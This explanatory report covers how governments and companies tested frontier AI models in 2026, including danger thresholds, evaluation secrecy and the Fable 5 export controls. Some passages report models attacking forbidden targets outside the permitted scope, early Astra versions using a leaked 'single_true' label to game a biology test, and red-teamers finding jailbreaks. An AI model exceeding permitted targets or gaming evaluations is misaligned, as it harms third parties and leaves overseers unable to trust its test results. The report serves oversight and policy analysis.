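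OpenAI had run its own tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions. On 9 September it updated the system card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Less than three weeks later, UK AISI published failures it had observed in a test setting of its own. Its researchers said that information from earlier incidents had helped them, and the institute had itself suffered an incident in July. The institute did not mention using classified intelligence, so a private tester with good records of past incidents could probably have designed a similar test.

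According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the American institute, CAISI, also found security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI then fixed them. This is good evidence that CAISI's staff were skilled and that a second team can find what the first overlooked. It is weaker evidence that the second team must come from government, because private security researchers often find flaws in other companies' products.

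### Biology

CAISI and SecureBio both tested GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology, and their conclusions sound quite different. CAISI and other US agencies tested whether the model could help experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They found no broad increase in this ability over a version of the older GPT-5 trained not to refuse requests. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still "a critical biosecurity consideration".

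Both can be right, because CAISI measured the change since an older model and SecureBio judged how capable the new one was. OpenAI had switched off the filters for SecureBio, but the model still refused so often in one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. CAISI had a version that refused less often, so it could examine abilities that SecureBio could not. However, the published account of CAISI's biology work is four sentences long, and SecureBio's is much fuller.

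Neither organisation tested whether people with the model could do more in a laboratory. Active Site, a private research group, had tested this with earlier models in a randomised trial published in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped pay for it. Some of the 153 novices in the trial could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. They all attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus.

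Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have failed to find a statistically significant difference about three times in four.

The researchers later combined the results of the individual tasks and estimated that the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might also have made success less likely. The results suggest that the models probably helped a little but didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

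By contrast, in the computer-based study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that tests on a computer can overstate how much a model would help a would-be attacker in the laboratory.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may not hold for later ones. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial of 2026 models. The participants were also novices, whereas much of the current concern is about people with training and money. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

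Private organisations have therefore produced the best public evidence on uplift in biology. A government could also run such a trial. The main obstacle to an up-to-date answer is the time and money needed to put 150 people through weeks of laboratory work while the models keep changing.

### Chinese models

In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, they published a joint test of a Chinese model.

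In autumn 2025, CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, trailed American models in capability and security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models.

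In the joint test, the institutes evaluated Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. They published their first results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model came out and before its weights were public. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, which the best models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

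On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in 10 attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it 6 and 7 times. The gap between 1 and 6 could plausibly be due to chance, but the gap between 0 and 20 out of 41 is far too large for that. Kimi K3's average was also roughly equal to the 16 steps averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up in UK AISI's test three months earlier.

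That fits the institute's other tests of open-weight models. AISI found that two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

Critics say that the testers fail to draw out Chinese models' full abilities. Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens, so it may have hit the 100-million-token limit while it was still making progress, and a set-up that suits American models may not suit a model that works differently. UK AISI accepts that its methods probably underestimate open-weight models slightly. But American models were also still improving at the limit, so raising it would not necessarily narrow the gap. The institutes called their assessment preliminary and acknowledged that they had estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

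The Chinese model Kimi K3's lower score doesn't show that it poses less risk than the American models, because a weaker model that helps everyone may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses most requests. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards disabled, which is right for comparing what the models can do, but most attackers would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack in the test, and once its weights were public, anyone could run it without supervision.

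CAISI also has a political interest in finding that Chinese models are weaker or less secure, since its job includes defending American interests abroad and its parent department promotes American industry. But other people can check much of this work. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench and made it public, the Chinese models' weights are available to anyone, and the British institute put its name to the joint results. The American models are much harder for outsiders to check, because only testers the developers approve can run them without safeguards.

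### The results that stay hidden

All these comparisons rely on results that someone chose to publish. CAISI has done dozens of evaluations, but its fullest public accounts are of Chinese models. Its findings on GPT-5.5 appeared as a few sentences in OpenAI's system card, with no figures. UK AISI publishes much more, but its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025, two years after the institute began testing. If either government has learned from a classified test that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, outsiders would not expect to hear about it.

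Companies also choose much of what is published. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which outside results go into their system cards, how much detail to give and whether to name the testers. They can also decide how much outside testers see. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, Irregular thanked OpenAI for a commitment to testing that was "reflected in the depth of evaluation we were able to conduct". The thanks may be well deserved, but another developer could have allowed a shallower test, and the published results might then have looked more reassuring.

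A hypothetical example shows how badly this can distort the comparison. Suppose a government institute tests 40 models and finds that the developers missed a danger in 8 of them, but classifies 7 of those findings. Private testers examine 10 models, find a missed danger in 2 and publish both findings. Both groups found missed dangers in 20% of the models they tested, but someone counting published findings would credit the private testers with twice as many as the government. If the developers had persuaded the private testers to keep both findings confidential, only the government would appear to have found anything.

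## Judging the results: independence, secrecy and publication

In the United States, the developer usually decides whether test results show that a model is too dangerous to release freely. It compares the results with danger levels that it wrote itself. Two decisions from September 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, show how much room for judgement this leaves.

### From scores to danger levels

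OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. The company believes that lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles, so it tests whether a model can work out why an experiment went wrong. It has four such tests, each with a warning score based on how well human experts do.

One of them has 60 multiple-choice questions and a warning score of 80%. OpenAI reports in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model answered 38 questions (63%) correctly. But Astra refused or sidestepped many of the others, and OpenAI counts every refusal as correct in case the model knew more than it showed. This raised the score to 54 questions (90%). Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 extra questions right to reach the warning score, and the result doesn't show whether it could have. Testing a helpful-only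 version would have given a clearer result.

Astra reached the warning score on three of the four tests, though OpenAI suspects that two of these have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, and says that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

The warning scores are even rougher for the next level, "Critical", which covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. For three of its four tests, OpenAI set the warning score after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the warning score on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, where the warning score was 0.60. If the experts had favoured 0.40, the same result would have been a warning.

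### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September it decided that Astra had, the first time it had rated any model so highly. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them
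- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's benchmark scores are the weaker part of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests exploitation of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, but OpenAI thinks the model's memory of old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it remembered. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

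The stronger evidence comes from tests on real products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, then watched. They could step in for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some protections in the public version, so they told Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

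OpenAI describes only these two targets, but its definition of Critical requires "many". In the system card's main outside check, Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A strict reader could therefore have rated Astra just below Critical, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. UK AISI's later Zero Energy result supports that choice, because Astra took over a well-protected network after receiving only an objective.

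OpenAI released Astra two days after it was rated Critical. The company's rules allow its leadership to release a model with that rating if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, compared with 92% for Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders.

The decision that the safeguards were good enough is harder to check than the rating. An internal advisory group based its recommendation on a confidential report, and OpenAI published a summary. Four private red-teaming organisations had looked for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

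OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had not been told to attack. It reported that in simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. In UK AISI's supply-chain test, published three and a half weeks after the release, Astra attacked outside the permitted area far more often than Sol. Both results may be right, since the tasks were different. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra much safer, which is a strong reason to have an outsider check the decision to release a model as well as its danger rating.

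### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

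Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It still gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than its other recent CB-1 models, including limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 are also at CB-1, but Anthropic judged them well below Opus 5.5 at helping to develop new weapons and gave them the narrower safeguards.

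The level therefore doesn't determine which safeguards a model gets. According to *Section 2*, another page of the same notes, Anthropic's February 2026 policy put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets the company respond to a model that is close to a threshold, as it did with Opus 5.5, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has broken its own rules.

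Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its CB-2 threshold once described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed this in version 3.3 of its policy to a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording sounds much harder to meet.

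The new wording appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026. The following month, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Under the old wording, at least as ConductAtlas summarises it, that finding might have put Mythos 5 over the threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid that outcome, and there are good reasons to want a more precise definition, but a company would not face this suspicion if it had no power to change the definition.

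*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, is the closest thing to an outside check on the Opus 5.5 decision, though it concerns a different model. It examined the public evidence behind Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, and agreed with the finding but called the evidence thin. Anthropic had relied mainly on the opinions of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons.

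The review also reported a suspicion that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, had not drawn out the model's full ability. Human participants had two to three hours, and the model had a million tokens. At the review's prices, the tokens cost about $50 and the human time $300 to $750. The comparison isn't exact, because the model also had access to a GPU (the kind of chip that runs AI models), but it suggests that the model might have scored higher with a larger budget.

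The review's most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders examine other risks, such as the model acting on its own. It suggests giving an outside assessor all the private data behind the decision, answering their questions and letting them publish a conclusion. SecureBio has described such an arrangement in a report on one of Anthropic's risk reports.

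### What each judge stands to gain

An AI company earns money by releasing models but would pay only part of the cost of a disaster they caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would earn a company $2 billion but has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $2 trillion. The expected cost is $4 billion, twice what the company would earn. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. The company can therefore expect to gain from the release, even if the benefits to customers are too small to prevent an expected loss for the world as a whole.

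The companies can reply by pointing to their own behaviour. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest training run until 28 August. It also accepted that the new safeguards would annoy paying customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

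These decisions probably cost both companies money. But a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company. The record is good evidence that companies will act when a danger is obvious, but weaker evidence about close decisions, such as the one on Mythos 5, where a slightly different threshold would change the decision.

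AI companies can limit independent testers' access or stop using them. OpenAI says its four red-teaming organisations became better at the work through long relationships with the company, which is probably true. But those relationships also give the testers something to lose if they embarrass OpenAI.

Published cases of testers softening their findings to please a developer are hard to find, though such cases would be unlikely to become public. Irregular called the growth in Astra's abilities "sharp" in the title of its report, and said that some of the flaws it found were severe. Concern for reputation offers some protection against softened findings, since a tester that reassured everyone shortly before a disaster would struggle to find clients. The LessWrong review did not depend on Anthropic's goodwill, but it was written without access to the company's private data.

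Governments have interests of their own. Intelligence agencies may want the abilities they are testing for, as the NSA's deputy director has made clear. If a test shows that a model can break into a popular phone, the agency may prefer to keep the phone's flaw secret for its own use. The WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread using an exploit widely reported to have leaked from the NSA.

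The NSA has to defend American networks as well as spy, so it has reasons to get flaws fixed. The knowledge of attackers that makes it a useful tester comes from its spy work, and a government could not easily get that knowledge without doing such work. But it could give the final judgement to people who do not run offensive operations.

A government may also punish companies it dislikes. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, and a hostile administration could use a secret test result in the same way. But in June the Trump administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, so the dispute did not determine every government decision about the company.

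The opposite danger is that officials will be too lenient with their own country's industry. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes critics' fear that the government might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to technology companies. CAISI's tests of Chinese models raise a related concern. But the administration persuaded OpenAI to restrict a release in June, which suggests that it does not put the industry's sales above everything else.

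### CAISI in 2026

CAISI's experience shows how some of these pressures work in practice. Its changes of director are the best-established part of the account, while most of the rest comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| When (2026) | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he became director | Reported as fact; some unnamed officials linked it to the administration's feud with Anthropic |
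| May | CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials told it to take the announcement down | Announcement public; instruction from unnamed sources |
| June | Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models | Unnamed sources |
| Summer | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months | Public |
| By November | Officials asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

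The accounts of May and June come from a Wall Street Journal story that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who stopped publication, and that the halt was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were working closely together and praised Cairncross, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction to stop publishing.

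Some public evidence fits the anonymous accounts. A national-security memo the White House published the same month names security officials in its section on AI threats but omits CAISI. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

The halt was partial. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, and CAISI helped write the October guidance on accidents. Neither was a new assessment of an American model, the kind of report from which Americans would learn most about the risks from their own companies. The stated reason for the halt also seems to no longer apply. The White House said in the summer that it had finished the testing framework required by the order, but in November Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

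The officials' motives are harder to establish. Security agencies are normally more secretive than a civilian standards body, so the halt could be an honest attempt to protect sensitive findings. But some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and resented an order that seemed to give CAISI's existing work to a new group.

OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's powers and publicly called for it to have more resources. This may reflect respect for the centre's work, since OpenAI had fixed flaws that CAISI found. Companies may also prefer a civilian tester that they deal with voluntarily to security officials who might delay their releases. People should at least ask which of these reasons matters more when a company campaigns for its own examiner.

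The request to report informally to the White House is the least certain of these events and potentially the most important. Some people think it could help CAISI by bringing it more prominence and perhaps more money. This view has some merit, because CAISI is short of money and a warning that reaches the president's staff directly may do more good than a report that nobody acts on.

But the White House had already shown that it could remove a director within days, and an informal arrangement leaves little record of what officials asked CAISI to test, change or hold back. A formal reporting line with published rules could give the centre the same influence with less risk to its independence. Congress could also increase its budget without moving it closer to the president.

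### What to keep secret

Publishing a test in full can help attackers. In its tests of Astra, Irregular found a flaw in a widely used database system that would let an attacker on the same network run code on the server. The flaw was still present in the latest version, so Irregular left out the product's name and the technical details. OpenAI did the same with one of its internal tests, in which all but one of the flaws were new.

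This reason for secrecy is strong but usually temporary, because the details become much less dangerous once the software's owners have fixed the flaw and users have installed the update. But the human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed with an update, so OpenAI keeps the attack scenarios it uses in biology out of its public reports, though it has shown them to a few trusted outsiders for comment.

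The US government goes further and classifies the threshold for covered frontier models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that a detailed public benchmark could show attackers how to measure and improve their own systems. But it points out that customers will not know which tests a model has passed, or what passing means, and that smaller developers cannot tell whether officials apply the rules consistently.

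Secrecy also makes mistakes in the tests themselves harder to find. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because the label on a hidden setting contained the phrase "single_true". In a public hacking benchmark, OpenAI found that the marking program could not reliably detect whether a model had exploited the intended flaw, and told the benchmark's developers how to improve it. Other testers can learn from both cases because OpenAI published them. A classified test may contain errors just as simple, and far fewer people could notice them.

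One of the main arguments in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) is that publishing the details of evaluations lets outsiders examine the methods and helps a young science improve. The paper adds that several developers already share many of these details privately with government institutes. That helps the institutes, but not university researchers or rival companies that may be making the same mistakes.

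The public also has a claim to know the results, apart from any benefit to science. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their models and others can check it. The recommendation is based partly on the history of consumer products and energy, where governments used the industry's expertise but also needed independent ways to verify its claims. The Associated Press makes a similar comparison with car safety, where a US agency crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. But publishing an exploit helps people break into computers, a kind of risk that publishing crash-test results doesn't carry.

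Testers can often publish their conclusions and methods without the dangerous details. Irregular gave its success rates and described the types of product affected. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed, including the August 2026 report linked in its Mythos 5.1 system card. A government can do the equivalent with an unclassified summary and a classified annex. In the summary, it could state which kinds of attack it tested, how many attempts it made, how the model compared with earlier ones and how confident the testers are. The annex would hold the exploits, the weapons information and anything that could expose an intelligence source.

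Readers of a summary have to trust whoever decided what to leave out. An official could move an embarrassing finding to the annex by claiming it was sensitive, just as a company could black it out. Readers could have more confidence if somebody with no stake in the result saw both versions and confirmed that the summary was fair. For a government report, this might be a congressional committee or outside scientist with security clearance.

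On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to senior officials about the administration's testing framework, Campus Technology reports. They asked how the government would decide that a model was a national-security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive businesses and governments to Chinese ones.

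The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could have answered most of the questions in public, because none required them to reveal an exploit or a source. The deadline passed on 2 September. The Associated Press's November report on the centre and Congress's questions about it mentions no reply, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

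## Voluntary testing: how the American and British arrangements work

An American developer can voluntarily show the government a new model through an agreement with CAISI or through the framework the senators asked about, which officials built under Executive Order 14409. UK AISI also relies on companies agreeing to provide their models. How well these arrangements work therefore depends on what companies will hand over and on what a government can do to a company it distrusts.

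### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since 5 May 2026. It renegotiated the two older agreements to match new instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that the administration had promised such partnerships in July 2025. By the time it delivered them, officials in Washington were already worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

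Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release, and can do research with the company. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix what CAISI finds. Later testing lets CAISI examine the version customers use and try jailbreaks or tools invented since the launch. Microsoft has also agreed to develop shared datasets and test procedures with government scientists.

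CAISI involves other agencies through TRAINS, a taskforce it chairs. TRAINS was formed in November 2024 and, according to NIST, had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. Its subjects include nuclear and radiological weapons, chemistry, biology, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. A developer can therefore make one agreement with a civilian agency and have specialists from several others help examine its model. The agreements also support tests in classified environments. NIST says that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the taskforce, but it does not say how often the nuclear laboratories have taken part or whether any of the five companies has had a classified test under its agreement.

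NIST announced the May agreements without publishing their text. The announcement leaves out how early a developer must provide a model, how long CAISI may test it, whether the agreement applies to every major model, whether the company can withdraw, and what happens if CAISI finds a serious danger and the company wants to go ahead anyway. The only hint on this last point is that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI can recommend a fix but cannot insist on one.

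The 2024 agreements had similar limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers.

### A model's path through the executive order

Executive Order 14409 set up a separate process for models with strong cyber abilities. According to the text in the Federal Register, it works like this:

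1. The developer approaches the government to find out whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for developing it, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials.
3. The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
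4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

The last step is supposed to give defenders a head start. A company that runs a power grid, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers have a model as good. The choice of partners also has commercial consequences, because the chosen companies get the most capable models before their competitors do.

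The order adds that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use these provisions to create a licensing scheme, but another clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

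The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order. The order also sets aside no time for the second step, although officials presumably need to use a model to measure it. If the benchmark takes ten days and the company has already fixed its launch date, that may leave less time for everything else.

The process covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus, or a chemical or nuclear weapon, would fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking. Biological, chemical and nuclear risks are left to CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce, which have no equivalent of the NSA director's decision and no published thresholds.

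Developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, because officials keep the criteria secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that foreign governments may object if their companies submit models to an American intelligence agency. A civilian agency like NIST would probably find it easier to persuade those companies to take part. The order gives the decision to the agency that knows most about the attackers, but some companies may be less willing to take part as a result.

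### The August framework and later changes

The White House said it completed the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks with the industry about next steps were under way. The administration didn't publish the framework or announce when testing would begin.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent back joint comments on a draft, Campus Technology reports. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, without government interference during development. The White House agreed. Companies often run such tests on real users, so some people may use a version before officials have examined it. Outsiders can't tell how large this exception is without the text of the framework.

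Very little is known about who takes part. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials to discuss the framework, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said later in August that his agency wanted access to "all" models, but he didn't say which companies were participating. Because he was describing what the NSA wanted, his statement is poor evidence of the access it has received.

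The NSA and CAISI now divide the work roughly by secrecy and subject. The NSA makes the classified assessments of cyber abilities, while CAISI manages the agreements and leads unclassified tests in cyber, biology and chemistry. A developer with a strong hacking model may therefore have to deal with both. In August the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do under the framework. The order requires officials to consult NIST about the benchmark, but it doesn't require the NSA director to consult NIST about a particular model. CAISI could therefore have months of test results on a model and no formal say in whether it is covered.

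By October the White House was trying to bring the two closer together. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

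The move might well reduce duplicated work. But Kratsios and Cairncross are among the people the NSA director must consult about covered models. If they supervise CAISSI too, a developer that disagrees with their view of its model will have fewer independent officials to turn to.

That month President Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the group has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations on cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who thinks Clayton's appointment helps the administration treat model safety as a national-security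 matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. The force's remit includes biology, which the executive order's testing process leaves out.

At the meeting on 3 December, officials and the six companies in the White House accord set dates for internal controls, external auditors and reviews by company boards. None of the milestones CNA lists involves giving the government a model to test. The administration was relying more on the companies to check themselves, while its own testing programme remained largely hidden.

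### How voluntary is it? The case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic did most of what developers are expected to do under a voluntary system. It gave the US government a preview of its new model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). In the weeks before the launch of Claude Fable 5, American officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak.

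On 12 June 2026, shortly after the launch, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5, or to give any foreign person access, including the company's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls such controls on AI models unprecedented. Americans could in theory have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

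#### The authority

Lutnick used export-control law, which lets the department send a company an "is informed" letter telling it privately that a certain export now needs a licence. Just Security says officials have regularly sent such letters to companies selling computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic became public within days. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that its stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

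Unlike an exported chip, a hosted AI model usually stays in the country when people abroad use it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company has "exported" anything when its model answers a question from someone abroad. If it hasn't, the department may have had much less power over Fable 5 than it assumed in its letter.

In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress also asked the Commerce Department to confirm which rule it had used, identify every other legal authority it had relied on, and explain more clearly how it had evaluated the models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

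#### The evidence

A private company appears to have prompted the government's action. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also builds its own AI models. According to S&P Global, Representative Pramila Jayapal later asked the Commerce official responsible for export controls at a hearing about a press report on the role of Amazon's chief executive, and he would neither confirm nor deny it.

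Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, the method found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

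This argument is about uplift. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, taking Fable 5 away from them would achieve very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but its claim was specific enough for others to test. The government's strongest reply would be that it knew something about Chinese or Russian plans that made a minor jailbreak more serious. It may have had such information, which no private tester could have supplied. But officials didn't publish even a summary of their reasoning, so readers can accept the case for the suspension only if they trust the people who ordered it.

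#### How access came back

In late June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that customers could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

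*Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would reach forbidden users. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with an order that disclaims any preclearance requirement.

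#### What it means for other developers

Companies can choose whether to take part in the tests, but they may not be free to keep a model on the market. That same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and the company agreed without a formal order (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models overnight, so we can infer little from its consent about what it would have done freely.

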